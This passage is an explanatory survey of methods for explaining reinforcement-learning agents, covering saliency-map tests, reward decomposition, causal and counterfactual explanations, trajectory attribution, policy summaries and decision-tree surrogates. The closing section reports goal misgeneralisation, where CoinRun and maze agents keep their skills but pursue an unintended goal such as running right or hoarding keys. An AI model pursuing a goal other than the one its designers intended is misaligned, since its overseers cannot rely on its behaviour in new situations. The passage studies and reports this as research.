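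Other researchers soon drew bolder conclusions from saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on these maps. In all 46, the researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. They ran an additional experiment for only three of the claims. Some claims could hardly have been tested, such as one that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

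### Testing the claims by changing the game

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues wrote them in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They then changed the game and checked whether the saliency changed as the claim implies. They did this in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which a researcher can move any object and have the game draw the new screen. Blurring pixels is a poor test because it produces screens that never occur in the game. They tested three claims on trained agents, using three kinds of saliency map for each.

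The best-known claim concerns Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can destroy bricks from behind, and a bright spot on the tunnel suggests that the agent is aiming at it. If so, the spot should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But the spot faded when the bricks moved left and brightened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left too didn't restore the pattern.

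This shows that the saliency depended on the location, not just the tunnel. It doesn't quite show that the agent wasn't aiming at tunnels, because Atrey and colleagues measured the saliency around the tunnel, not where the ball went. The original inference also used evidence from one row of the table to draw a conclusion about another. Gajcin and Dusparic class saliency maps as local explanations, which account for one decision, but aiming at tunnels is a strategy that extends over many decisions.

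The second game was Amidar, in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's reward over time, typically because the agent died early, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to the original. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27.

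The map correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but not how it mattered or which change would reduce its reward the most. Part of this mismatch is expected, because saliency concerns the action scores and reward is an outcome. A feature can strongly affect an action without affecting the return, as at the car's first junction, so a brighter region is not necessarily more important to the return.

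The third claim, which had looked obvious to people watching the game, was that enemies become more salient as they approach. This would suggest that the agent has learned to watch for nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was close to zero for most of the five enemies. For one it was −0.28 and highly significant, so the observations alone don't rule out a weak effect. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations all lay between −0.07 and 0.04, so the pattern was mostly absent.

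Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring but can't explain an agent without further experiments. They tested only three claims about two games, but their conclusion doesn't depend on how often such claims fail. All three claims were based on saliency maps, and they found what was wrong with the claims only by changing the game.

### Later tests

One reason saliency maps mislead is that an agent's output can mix two targets of explanation, the predicted return and the choice of action. Many agents compute a value for each action and choose the action with the highest value. Suppose an agent values moving left at 10 and moving right at 8, and covering the score display lowers these values to 6 and 4. The display looks important because the value of moving left falls by 4, but the agent still chooses left because its value remains 2 higher than that of moving right.

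Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, measured the two effects separately. They blacked out the whole screen, restored its pixels from most to least salient, and recorded how quickly two quantities recovered: the value of the chosen action, and its advantage, which is roughly its lead over the agent's other options. These are the average scores over 1,000 screens of the game Frostbite, where higher is better:

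| Ranking of the pixels | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, which covers patches and records the drop in value | 5.65 | 0.59 |
| SARFA, which looks for effects specific to the chosen action | 1.53 | 1.22 |
| Random order | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Occlusion found the pixels that affect the estimated return, and SARFA found those that affect the agent's choice of action. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the displayed score, though maps from other methods regularly did. Which method to use therefore depends on whether the aim is to explain the agent's predictions or its behaviour.

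Their results also depended on how they hid the pixels. When they used random colours instead of black, no method did better than hiding pixels in a random order, as measured by the advantage in Frostbite. SARFA recovered when its own maps were also made with noise, but then did little better than chance when pixels were blacked out. A map may therefore show only how sensitive the agent is to one way of altering the image. The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the network's output layer, even though that layer affects the choice of action most directly. Measuring the effect on only the chosen action, instead of all actions, largely fixed this.

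*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) combines saliency with the kind of experiment that Atrey and colleagues asked for. It adds up the saliency within each object on the screen, averages it over 50 screens and follows it through training. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO reached similar scores, so performance alone would not have revealed the difference.

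The researchers then recoloured the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which had little saliency, did not measurably affect any of the agents. This is better evidence than an untested interpretation of a heatmap, because the saliency predicted which agents would fail and the prediction could have been wrong. With ten agents per algorithm, the result is also unlikely to be a quirk of one training run.

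In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, the agents' saliency maps still highlighted that ball to some extent. In later trials, researchers saw the agents sometimes play it instead of the ball that earned reward, a wasteful habit the maps had suggested. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change the agents' preferences.

Another claim by Beylier and colleagues is less secure. Simulated arms that had to press coloured buttons relied more on the sense of their own joints than on vision, which they interpret as possible overfitting to buttons that never moved. When they trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm, those agents paid more attention to the buttons, which shows that the training environment affects what an agent learns to use. Shifting the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones would test for overfitting more directly.

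Such experiments are still uncommon. Of the 238 works in Saulières's survey that deal directly with explaining reinforcement learning, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method, and the same number include a user study.

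## Why the agent chose one action over another

People who question an agent's action usually have an alternative in mind. A passenger whose car turns left, for example, may wonder why it didn't turn right. A Shapley value can show which features of the state raised the probability of turning left, but not the expected reward for doing so. An explanation of the choice between two actions can describe the consequences the agent expects from each, or the training experiences that led it to prefer one.

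### Comparing rewards part by part

An agent's value for action a in state s, written Q(s, a), doesn't reveal why it is higher than the value of another action. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, point out that the reward is often a sum of parts that already have a meaning, such as fuel costs and crash penalties. They keep the parts separate and learn a value for each, so that

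Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a),

where c runs over the types of reward. Suppose a vehicle can go left or right:

| | Fuel | Crash risk | Goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −2 | −1 | 8 | 5 |
| Right | −1 | −6 | 9 | 2 |
| Left minus right | −1 | 5 | −1 | 3 |

The bottom row shows why the agent chose to go left. Going left uses more fuel and does slightly worse on the goal, but the lower crash risk outweighs both.

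With ten or more types of reward, such a row becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the chosen action's disadvantages. They add up the disadvantages, here 1 + 1 = 2, and then add the advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that total. The lower crash risk contributes 5, so it is sufficient by itself.

Sometimes one advantage is not enough to outweigh the disadvantages. If the advantages are 4, 3 and 1 and the disadvantages are 5 and 1, the first two advantages are needed to outweigh the total disadvantage of 6. The method also reports the disadvantage of 5 to show why the second advantage is necessary, since 5 alone outweighs the advantage of 4.

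These explanations can mislead if the agent learns each part's value independently. Suppose one path at a fork leads to gold worth 10 and the other to treasure worth 15. The agent learns the value of gold as if it will take the first path, and the value of treasure as if it will take the second. The two values add up to 25, although the agent can collect only one of the rewards. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by first finding the action with the highest total and then updating every part as if the agent will take that action. Before the fork, treasure is then worth 15 and gold 0. The researchers proved that this method converges to the best policy and to the correct value for each part, provided that the agent stores its values in a table.

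In the paper's grid world, an agent with independently learned parts stopped directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The separate values showed that it did this because taking the treasure would have ended the game, while every other move still seemed to leave both the treasure and some gold within reach.

A different problem appeared in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Designers often add shaping rewards to guide learning, such as a reward for staying close to the landing pad. These rewards governed almost all the decisions of agents that landed well, and the crash penalty hardly mattered. Another agent had large positive values for rewards that could only be negative, which exposed a training error that is hard to notice in the total value alone. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies the same approach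 to actor-critic agents, which train a policy alongside their value estimates.

### Causal chains from an action to a reward

Reward decomposition can show that the agent expects fewer crashes on the left, but not how going left would prevent them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) provides that explanation with an action influence model, a graph of causes and effects in which every arrow is labelled with the action that produces the effect. A person draws the arrows, and the program estimates the strength of each effect from the agent's experience during training.

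The main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base and an army. Supply depots let players train more soldiers, who can earn rewards by destroying enemy units and buildings. To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards, then reports the beginning and end of the chain and leaves out most of the middle. The resulting explanation is that the agent built it to have more supply depots, because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

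To explain why the agent didn't build barracks, the program estimates the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice and reports only how they differ from the agent's current situation. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot and would need three for barracks to be the better choice.

Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. The participants watched clips of an agent playing, asked why it did or didn't take certain actions, and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

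| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal group did significantly better than the last two groups, but not significantly better than the group with more detail. The gain is modest. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching.

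Participants also rated the causal explanations higher for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail than explanations that only named variables. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent did not differ significantly, even though their predictions did. Trust did not differ significantly either. The trust result is not necessarily a failure, since a good explanation of a poor player should not increase trust in it, and the researchers suggest that their agent may not have deserved more.

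A more serious objection is that the model describes the environment rather than how the agent chooses. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same group, concedes that the group's earlier explanations give reasons in favour of an action, which need not be the reasons the agent chose it. An agent could build supply depots out of a habit left over from training, and the model could still give a sensible causal explanation for it.

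The later method therefore adds a surrogate for the policy, a small decision tree trained to predict the agent's actions. The method takes the conditions for an action from the tree and uses the causal graph to remove those with no causal connection to the action. In StarCraft II, the tree predicted 97% of the agent's actions, compared with at most 95% for the earlier model. For a simulated walking robot, it predicted only 68%, so explanations based on it would be unreliable there.

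The researchers also asked 30 people to explain agents' behaviour in their own words. Many of the 240 explanations mentioned a future action that the current one would make possible. For example, building barracks enables the agent to train soldiers. The new method predicts this later, or distal, action and includes it in the explanation: the agent trains a soldier so that it can attack.

In a study with 90 people, these explanations helped most when participants had to cooperate with the agent. With them, participants chose the right action 81% of the time, compared with 50% with the earlier causal explanations and 46% with no explanation. In the two tasks where participants only had to predict the agent's actions, the new explanations worked clearly better than none, but not significantly better than the earlier ones. Knowing what the agent will do later seems especially useful to someone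 who has to prepare for it.

### What the agent expects to happen

Neither the causal graph nor the decision tree records what the agent itself learned to expect. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, collect this information during training. Alongside each value, their agent learns a belief map H(s, a), which lists how often it expects to visit each state and take each action there, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives the value:

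Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[s′, a′] × R(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. Take the robot two steps from its charger, with a discount factor of 0.9. For moving right, the map contains 1 for the first step and 0.9 for the second, which gives the same value as before, 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The map stays consistent with the values because both follow the same update rule. They agree if both start at zero, and each update changes them in the same proportion. The proof covers agents that store their values in a table. It fails for neural networks because their random starting weights break the agreement before training begins.

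Yau and colleagues argue that it is impossible, in general, to recover what an agent expects to happen from its values after training. In their example, an agent chooses twice between up and down. Going up twice earns 2, going down twice also earns 2, and a mixed route earns 1. The starting state is worth 2 on either of the best routes, so its value alone doesn't show which one the agent expects to take. Even without ties, a value of 5 could represent a certain reward of 5 or an even chance of 10 and nothing.

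The argument is right about values alone, but it doesn't rule out every explanation after training. Anyone with the agent and a simulator can run the agent and see where it goes. But the simulation shows what would happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. When Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experiences, it stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it did this because it overestimated how often it would go bust, an error that a simulation of the real game would not have revealed.

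The same ambiguity limits how well anyone can check a belief map. A map that doesn't add up to the value must be wrong, but one that does may still show the wrong route, since both of the best routes add up to 2. The update rule removes this doubt for tables, while for neural networks the check can expose errors but can't confirm that a map is right. Belief maps are also hard to read when there are many states, so the researchers suggest replacing the states with concepts people recognise, such as a pinned piece in chess.

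They call the expected states "intended outcomes", which goes too far, because an agent can expect a side effect without acting for its sake. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be at least as good once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the vehicle example, going left has a total of 5 and going right has a total of 2. If the right-hand route had the same low crash risk as the left, its total would rise to 7, so the vehicle intended to avoid a crash. If it had the left-hand route's fuel cost instead, its total would fall to 1, so the vehicle expected to burn the extra fuel but did not intend to.

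Saulières finds that most methods that explain a choice by its expected outcome describe future states (16 works) rather than rewards (10 works). More recent methods add timing. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) break down an action's expected outcomes by when they will occur. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* breaks down expected rewards in the same way and reports that existing Atari agents can learn to do this with little loss of performance. The agents need further training, so this result is consistent with Yau and colleagues.

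### What would have changed the choice

As in the loan example, a counterfactual explanation of an agent can change only the current input. Gajcin and Dusparic describe two methods that do this for Atari games. The first, which needs access to the agent's network, searches a compressed representation of the screen for a similar state in which the agent would act differently, and then draws that state. The second trains a separate network to turn screens that lead to one action into realistic screens that lead to another, and needs only the agent's choices.

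Both can produce a state that looks similar to the current one but is many moves away in the game. If the agent on the grid held the red key instead of the blue one, only one feature would differ, but the agent might have to walk all the way back and swap keys to reach that state. A more useful counterfactual would change the earlier event: if the agent had picked up the red key, it would now be heading for the red lock.

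Gajcin and Dusparic propose that the change may also lie in the agent's goal, its preferences, an outside event or the social rules it follows. For example, a self-driving taxi could reassure a passenger worried about a detour by explaining that it is collecting someone else and would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to drop the passenger off first. The change may lead to a different plan or policy as well as a different action, because few passengers care about a single small turn of the steering wheel.

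Claims about how an agent would act with a different goal can be harder to test than claims about how it would act in a different state. To check whether a blocked road affected the agent's choice, a researcher can unblock the road in a simulator and run the agent again. Testing a different goal is just as easy if the policy takes its goal as an input. If the agent was trained for one fixed goal, the researcher has to train a new agent, and the result describes that agent rather than the original.

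Decomposed rewards allow a rough check of how preferences affect the choice. If crash risk counted w times as much as it does now, going left would be worth 6 − w and going right 8 − 6w, so the vehicle would go right if w were below 0.4. This is only approximate because the calculation keeps the vehicle's later decisions the same, and a vehicle that gave crashes less weight would probably make different ones.

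### Which experiences led to the choice

An agent may expect a crash on the right because of what happened in its training data. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, trace decisions back to such experiences. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories and never acts during training. Ideally, they would find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal changes the decision, but there are far too many sets to try. They therefore remove whole clusters:

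1. A sequence model computes an embedding for each trajectory, and a variant of k-means that chooses the number of clusters groups the embeddings.
2. For each cluster, they train a new agent on all the data except that cluster, keeping everything else the same.
3. In the state of interest, they find the clusters whose removal changes the action most.
4. If several clusters tie, they choose the one whose removal changes an embedding of the whole dataset least.

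In a grid world with 60 trajectories, one move to the right was traced partly to trajectories that never came near the agent's position. A map of the current state could not have shown this influence. Only three of the ten clusters of trajectories accounted for all the decisions examined.

The results for Seaquest, a submarine game, are less convincing. Removing any one of the eight clusters changed the action in about 90% to 94% of cases, so it is hard to credit one cluster with a particular decision. Training again on all the data with a different random seed would show how many actions change even when no cluster is removed.

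The two clusters credited with the most decisions (31% and 26%) were also the two whose removal changed the dataset embedding least, which suggests that the last step had a large influence on the answers. Removing either one slightly raised the agent's estimated return. Removing another cluster cut that estimate from 86 to 3, yet the method credited that cluster with only 3% of decisions.

Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people which trajectory best explained a move in the grid world. In 70% of cases, people chose a trajectory that the method had selected. The researchers interpret the other 30% as people failing to identify the real causes, but then no answer could have counted against the method. In a reproducibility study of *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) found partial support for the paper's three other main claims but could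 not support its claim about human judgement.

*Know your Trajectory* (2025) notes that the clusters can be hard to interpret. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) argues that a long trajectory may contain several behaviours, and attributes actions to shorter segments instead. *TREX* (2026) extends trajectory explanations to agents that balance several objectives.

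None of this transfers easily to agents that collect their own data. If an agent learns from an early crash to avoid a road, it will gather no more data there, so the crash affects both what the agent learns and what it experiences later. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this feedback loop by explaining one round of training at a time. Within a round the data is fixed, and each record contains the state, action and reward for one step, along with an estimate of the action's advantage.

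One way to explain an agent's choice is to measure whether learning from a record makes the chosen action more likely. Suppose a network has two parameters, and the logarithm of the action's probability rises by 2 for each unit increase in the first and by 1 for each unit increase in the second. If learning from a record changes the parameters by (1, −1), the record's influence is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, which is positive, so the record makes the action more likely. This measure covers only the latest training round and leaves out how earlier rounds shaped the data.

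Following the most influential records from round to round shows how a preference develops. Hu and colleagues did this for a simulated car that learned to slow down when close behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential records paired slowing down with a good result, or another action with a bad one, in almost any situation. Later, they came mostly from situations where the car was also close behind another vehicle. Near the end of training, most records had little influence and no clear pattern remained.

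The researchers also looked for records that reduced the agent's expected return. Many had a wrong advantage estimate, such as one that rewarded a step away from the goal. To test this explanation, the researchers removed the most harmful records before each update, and the agents learned faster and reached higher returns in tasks ranging from simple navigation to training language models on human feedback.

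## What the agent does across all situations

A city deciding whether to allow self-driving taxis needs to know how they drive in general. Explanations of single decisions aren't enough, because a policy covers every state the agent could meet, usually far too many for anyone to review. Researchers have two main shortcuts: a summary, which shows a few revealing moments of the agent's behaviour, and a surrogate, which imitates the whole policy in a form that people can read.

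### Choosing the moments to show

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines a summary as a set of k trajectories, each with the same number of consecutive states and actions. Random trajectories would mostly show a taxi driving straight ahead. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, instead looks for states where the choice of action matters most. It scores each state by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action values:

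I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Suppose the taxi can keep its speed, accelerate or brake. On an open road, the values of these actions are 10, 9.5 and 9, a gap of 1. Behind a lorry, they are 6, −4 and 5, a gap of 10, so the summary includes the situation with the lorry. The gap measures how much worse the worst action is than the best, not how hard it is to choose the best one. Behind the lorry, the values of keeping speed and braking differ by only 1.

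If the taxi often drives behind lorries, the largest gaps may all come from nearly identical scenes, and the viewer learns nothing about junctions or pedestrians. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new candidate with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that state only if the candidate has a larger gap. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects the most diverse set of clips. In that study, viewers sometimes couldn't tell which part of the behaviour a clip was highlighting.

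A summary can easily miss a rare failure. For one comparison, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used HIGHLIGHTS to choose 20 moments from 300 episodes. If an agent fails in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, there is a 74% chance that 300 episodes contain no failure, and then no selection rule can include one in the summary.

More episodes would not fully solve the problem, because the gap depends on the agent's estimates. Suppose the taxi doesn't recognise black ice and values its actions there at 8, 7.5 and 7, although accelerating is really worth −20. The estimated gap is 1, so the icy road looks as unimportant as the open one. HIGHLIGHTS can therefore miss dangers the agent hasn't learned about, although it is good at finding those the agent has learned to avoid. It can also miss a taxi that wastes a little time at every junction, since no single decision matters much.

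In *I Don't Think So* (2021), Amitai and Amir point out that summaries can make a good agent and a poor one look alike. Both may reach the goal and avoid the obvious dangers, and HIGHLIGHTS tends to select these moments for each. Amitai and Amir instead show situations where the two agents disagree.

### Copying a policy into a tree

A surrogate covers every state, including those that a summary leaves out. The obvious way to build one is to record the states that the trained network visits and the actions it takes, then fit a decision tree to these examples. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the network's actions as the labels.

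The method often fails because the tree's mistakes change what it encounters next. A taxi that always stays in its lane never visits the verge, so its records contain no examples of steering back. If the tree drifts towards the verge, it has to act in states it wasn't trained on, and its next mistake may take it further off the road. Suppose the tree has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step trip. On average, it is off course for one step if it recovers at once and about 37 if it never recovers. A classifier doesn't have this problem when it misclassifies a loan application, because the mistake doesn't change the next application.

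Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with an algorithm called VIPER:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the expert, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the expert would take there, and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the examples, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V and Q are the expert's values.
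4. Fit a decision tree to this training set and start the next round.
5. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

The first two steps come from an earlier algorithm, DAgger. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that DAgger ignores the expert's action values. VIPER adds the weights in the third step. If the expert always takes its highest-valued action, the weights are the same gaps that HIGHLIGHTS uses, so the taxi's state behind the lorry is ten times as likely to enter the training set as its state on the open road. Because of the weights, the tree's limited number of branches are used for states where a mistake could lose a lot of reward.

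Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to explain the weights. A prize of 30 lies behind a side door near the left end, and a prize of 29.5 lies at the right end. The expert walks left and goes through the door. A copy that always walks left makes only one mistake, at the door, and earns nothing. A copy that always walks right disagrees with the expert almost everywhere but earns 29.5. Counting mistakes therefore favours the copy that earns nothing, while adding up the reward lost through those mistakes favours the copy that always walks right.

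The right-walking copy can replace the expert with no loss of reward, but it explains the expert's behavior badly because the expert goes left. So a surrogate can earn as much reward as the original without describing how the original behaves.

In Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that achieved the maximum score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459. The expert network played from images, whereas the trees used the positions and movements of the ball and paddle. Even a tree that copied the network's play perfectly would therefore not show how the network extracts this information from the screen.

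### When the copy has its own faults

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test runs. But a program that checked every allowed starting position found one from which the paddle could miss. The ball started near the edge of the screen, and the paddle moved back and forth. After the researchers added a node to fix this, the program proved that the tree never loses.

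The original network didn't make this mistake, though it may make others that nobody has found. The proof applies only to the repaired tree, so it is valuable if that tree replaces the network, as with threshold trees for clusterings.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, show that one surrogate can match the agent's actions more often than another and still perform much worse. They trained surrogates only on states that the agent visited, without VIPER's later rounds. For one agent in Lunar Lander, a decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78% of states but earned 45.6% of the agent's return. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action, agreed in 73% of states and earned 198.4% of the agent's return.

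Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure of a surrogate and agreement with the agent as secondary. This makes sense if the surrogate will replace the agent, but not if it is meant to explain the agent. A surrogate that lands far better than the agent lacks some of the agent's faults, which are probably what a user most needs to know about.

They also tried linear regression, which did much worse. With the most successful of the three agents, its return was −258.1% of the original's, partly because errors accumulated until the lander crashed. The method also predicts an action's number and rounds it, although the numbers are arbitrary. The left engine is 1, the main engine 2 and the right engine 3, so a prediction halfway between left and right fires the main engine.

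### Policies that are readable from the start

The alternative is to train the agent with a readable policy from the start, such as a small tree, a set of rules, an equation or a short program. The explanation then can't misdescribe the policy, because they are the same thing. However, such policies can be hard to train. Bastani and colleagues tested an earlier method that learns a tree directly, using cart-pole, where a cart has to balance a pole. After 200,000 practice runs, it scored 104.3 out of 200, although VIPER had found a three-node tree with a perfect score. Later methods narrow this gap, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* reports that VIPER's trees are not the best possible compromise between size and performance.

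Readable policies are the largest group in Saulières's survey, which covers papers up to 2024. Of its works on whole policies, 54 train a readable policy directly and 34 build a surrogate. Half of the surrogates are decision trees, and only one of those works, *MAVIPER* (2022), deals with several agents. Another 29 works summarise the policy, 49 make the agent's environment easier to understand, and 10 provide visual tools. Only two of the summaries compare policies, although people often want an explanation to help them choose between agents.

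Some surrogates are graphs instead of trees. Each node groups similar states in which the agent takes the same action, and each arrow gives the probability of moving to another group. A tree shows what the taxi does at a red light, and a graph also shows what usually happens next.

A policy can have a readable form and still be hard to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through a deep VIPER tree's calculation themselves, even though each decision can in principle be traced. The features may also be meaningless. The trees of Qian and colleagues split on quantities such as vertical speed in Lunar Lander, but in the video game Ms. Pac-Man they split on 16 numbers computed by a neural network. A typical rule there tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The published trees are also cut off at a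 depth of three, while the reported results come from the full trees, so readers don't know how well the short versions match the agent.

In the same study, a Ms. Pac-Man agent chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so its surrogate tree was a single leaf. A ranking of important features would not have made this behavior obvious.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared many readable policies and found that no type offered the best balance of readability and performance across all tasks. It used automatic measures of how easily a person could work out the action from the state, and these led to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. Saulières says the field needs shared measures of this kind, along with more comparisons, user studies and better interfaces.

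### Whether people can judge the agent

A useful explanation should improve people's decisions about an agent. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 people who corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava in a grid world. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system proposed a new policy, which could be better or worse than the old one. Most participants watched both policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw the policies on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no demonstration and received every update automatically.

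When the new policy was worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the most contrasting board chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the corrected board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, and many of them accepted the harmful update. They were better at judging improvements on the corrected board itself, with 89.8% correct against 77.7%. The significance tests appear to treat one person's repeated choices as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty, but the first difference, about 30 percentage points, is hard to dismiss.

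Despite this difference, the two groups were about equally satisfied with their explanations. The less effective demonstrations were rated 4.98 out of 7, and the more effective ones 4.90. People also felt that the corrected board showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent. They were right, but seeing that change doesn't help them judge the agent in other situations.

Showing only the most contrasting board can also mislead people. Suppose a new policy scores one point more on 17 boards and ten points less on the remaining one. It is better on average, but the demonstration would show only the board where it is worse. It might still be right to show a taxi's serious failure in one situation, but people judging a game-playing agent would also need its average score.

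Written summaries raise a similar problem. Admoni and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of what an agent observed and did over 50 episodes, and asked it to summarise the agent's behaviour. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text was better than a HIGHLIGHTS video for understanding the agent. The participants then had to match a summary to one of three agents (goal-directed, short-sighted or random). Text and video did not differ significantly in accuracy for any of the three, but readers of the text were significantly more confident in their answers for the short-sighted agent.

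Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's behaviour. The language model had no access to the agent's network, so it guessed these reasons from what the agent did. Six researchers with experience in training agents compared the summaries with videos and judged most of the descriptions correct, with an average precision of 0.82 when partly correct points count as half. But all three researchers who assessed one of the agents rejected the statement that it frequently checked for walls.

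People can predict behaviour more accurately when an explanation contains the information they need for the prediction. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that people predicted a team's behaviour more accurately when explanations included how the agents' tasks depended on one another and which conditions were uncertain than when they described each agent separately.

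What people are asked to predict also matters. Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants a decision tree and four Ms. Pac-Man states, and asked which action the tree would choose. A correct answer shows that someone can follow the tree, but the agent may act differently. Testing the explanation would require participants to predict the agent's action, including in states where it differs from the tree's.

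## What the agent plans and what it pursues

Policy summaries and surrogate trees can accurately describe what an agent does in tested situations without showing what it will do in new ones. Suppose that in every test of a taxi, another car was already waiting at the red light. The taxi may have learned to stop for red lights or to stop behind cars. Both descriptions fit the tests, but only a taxi that had learned the first would stop at a red light with no car waiting. The agent's goal, meaning the outcome its behaviour tends to bring about even when circumstances change, therefore needs to be explained separately. A plan is a sequence of future actions that the agent represents internally and that influences what it does now.

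### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on varied, computer-generated levels. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The goals "get the coin" and "go right" therefore led to the same reward in every training level.

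The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended reward. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would also get no reward, but that would be a capability failure.

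An agent can get the coin without pursuing it, because a player often runs into the coin in passing. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small advantage may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Go right" is only one of several goals that fit the agents' behavior. They could also have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

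These agents consist of an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the return. The designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the actor went right. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no measurable difference to it. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall.

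The same ambiguity can arise between two visible features. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. In another maze, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the agents collected all of them before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

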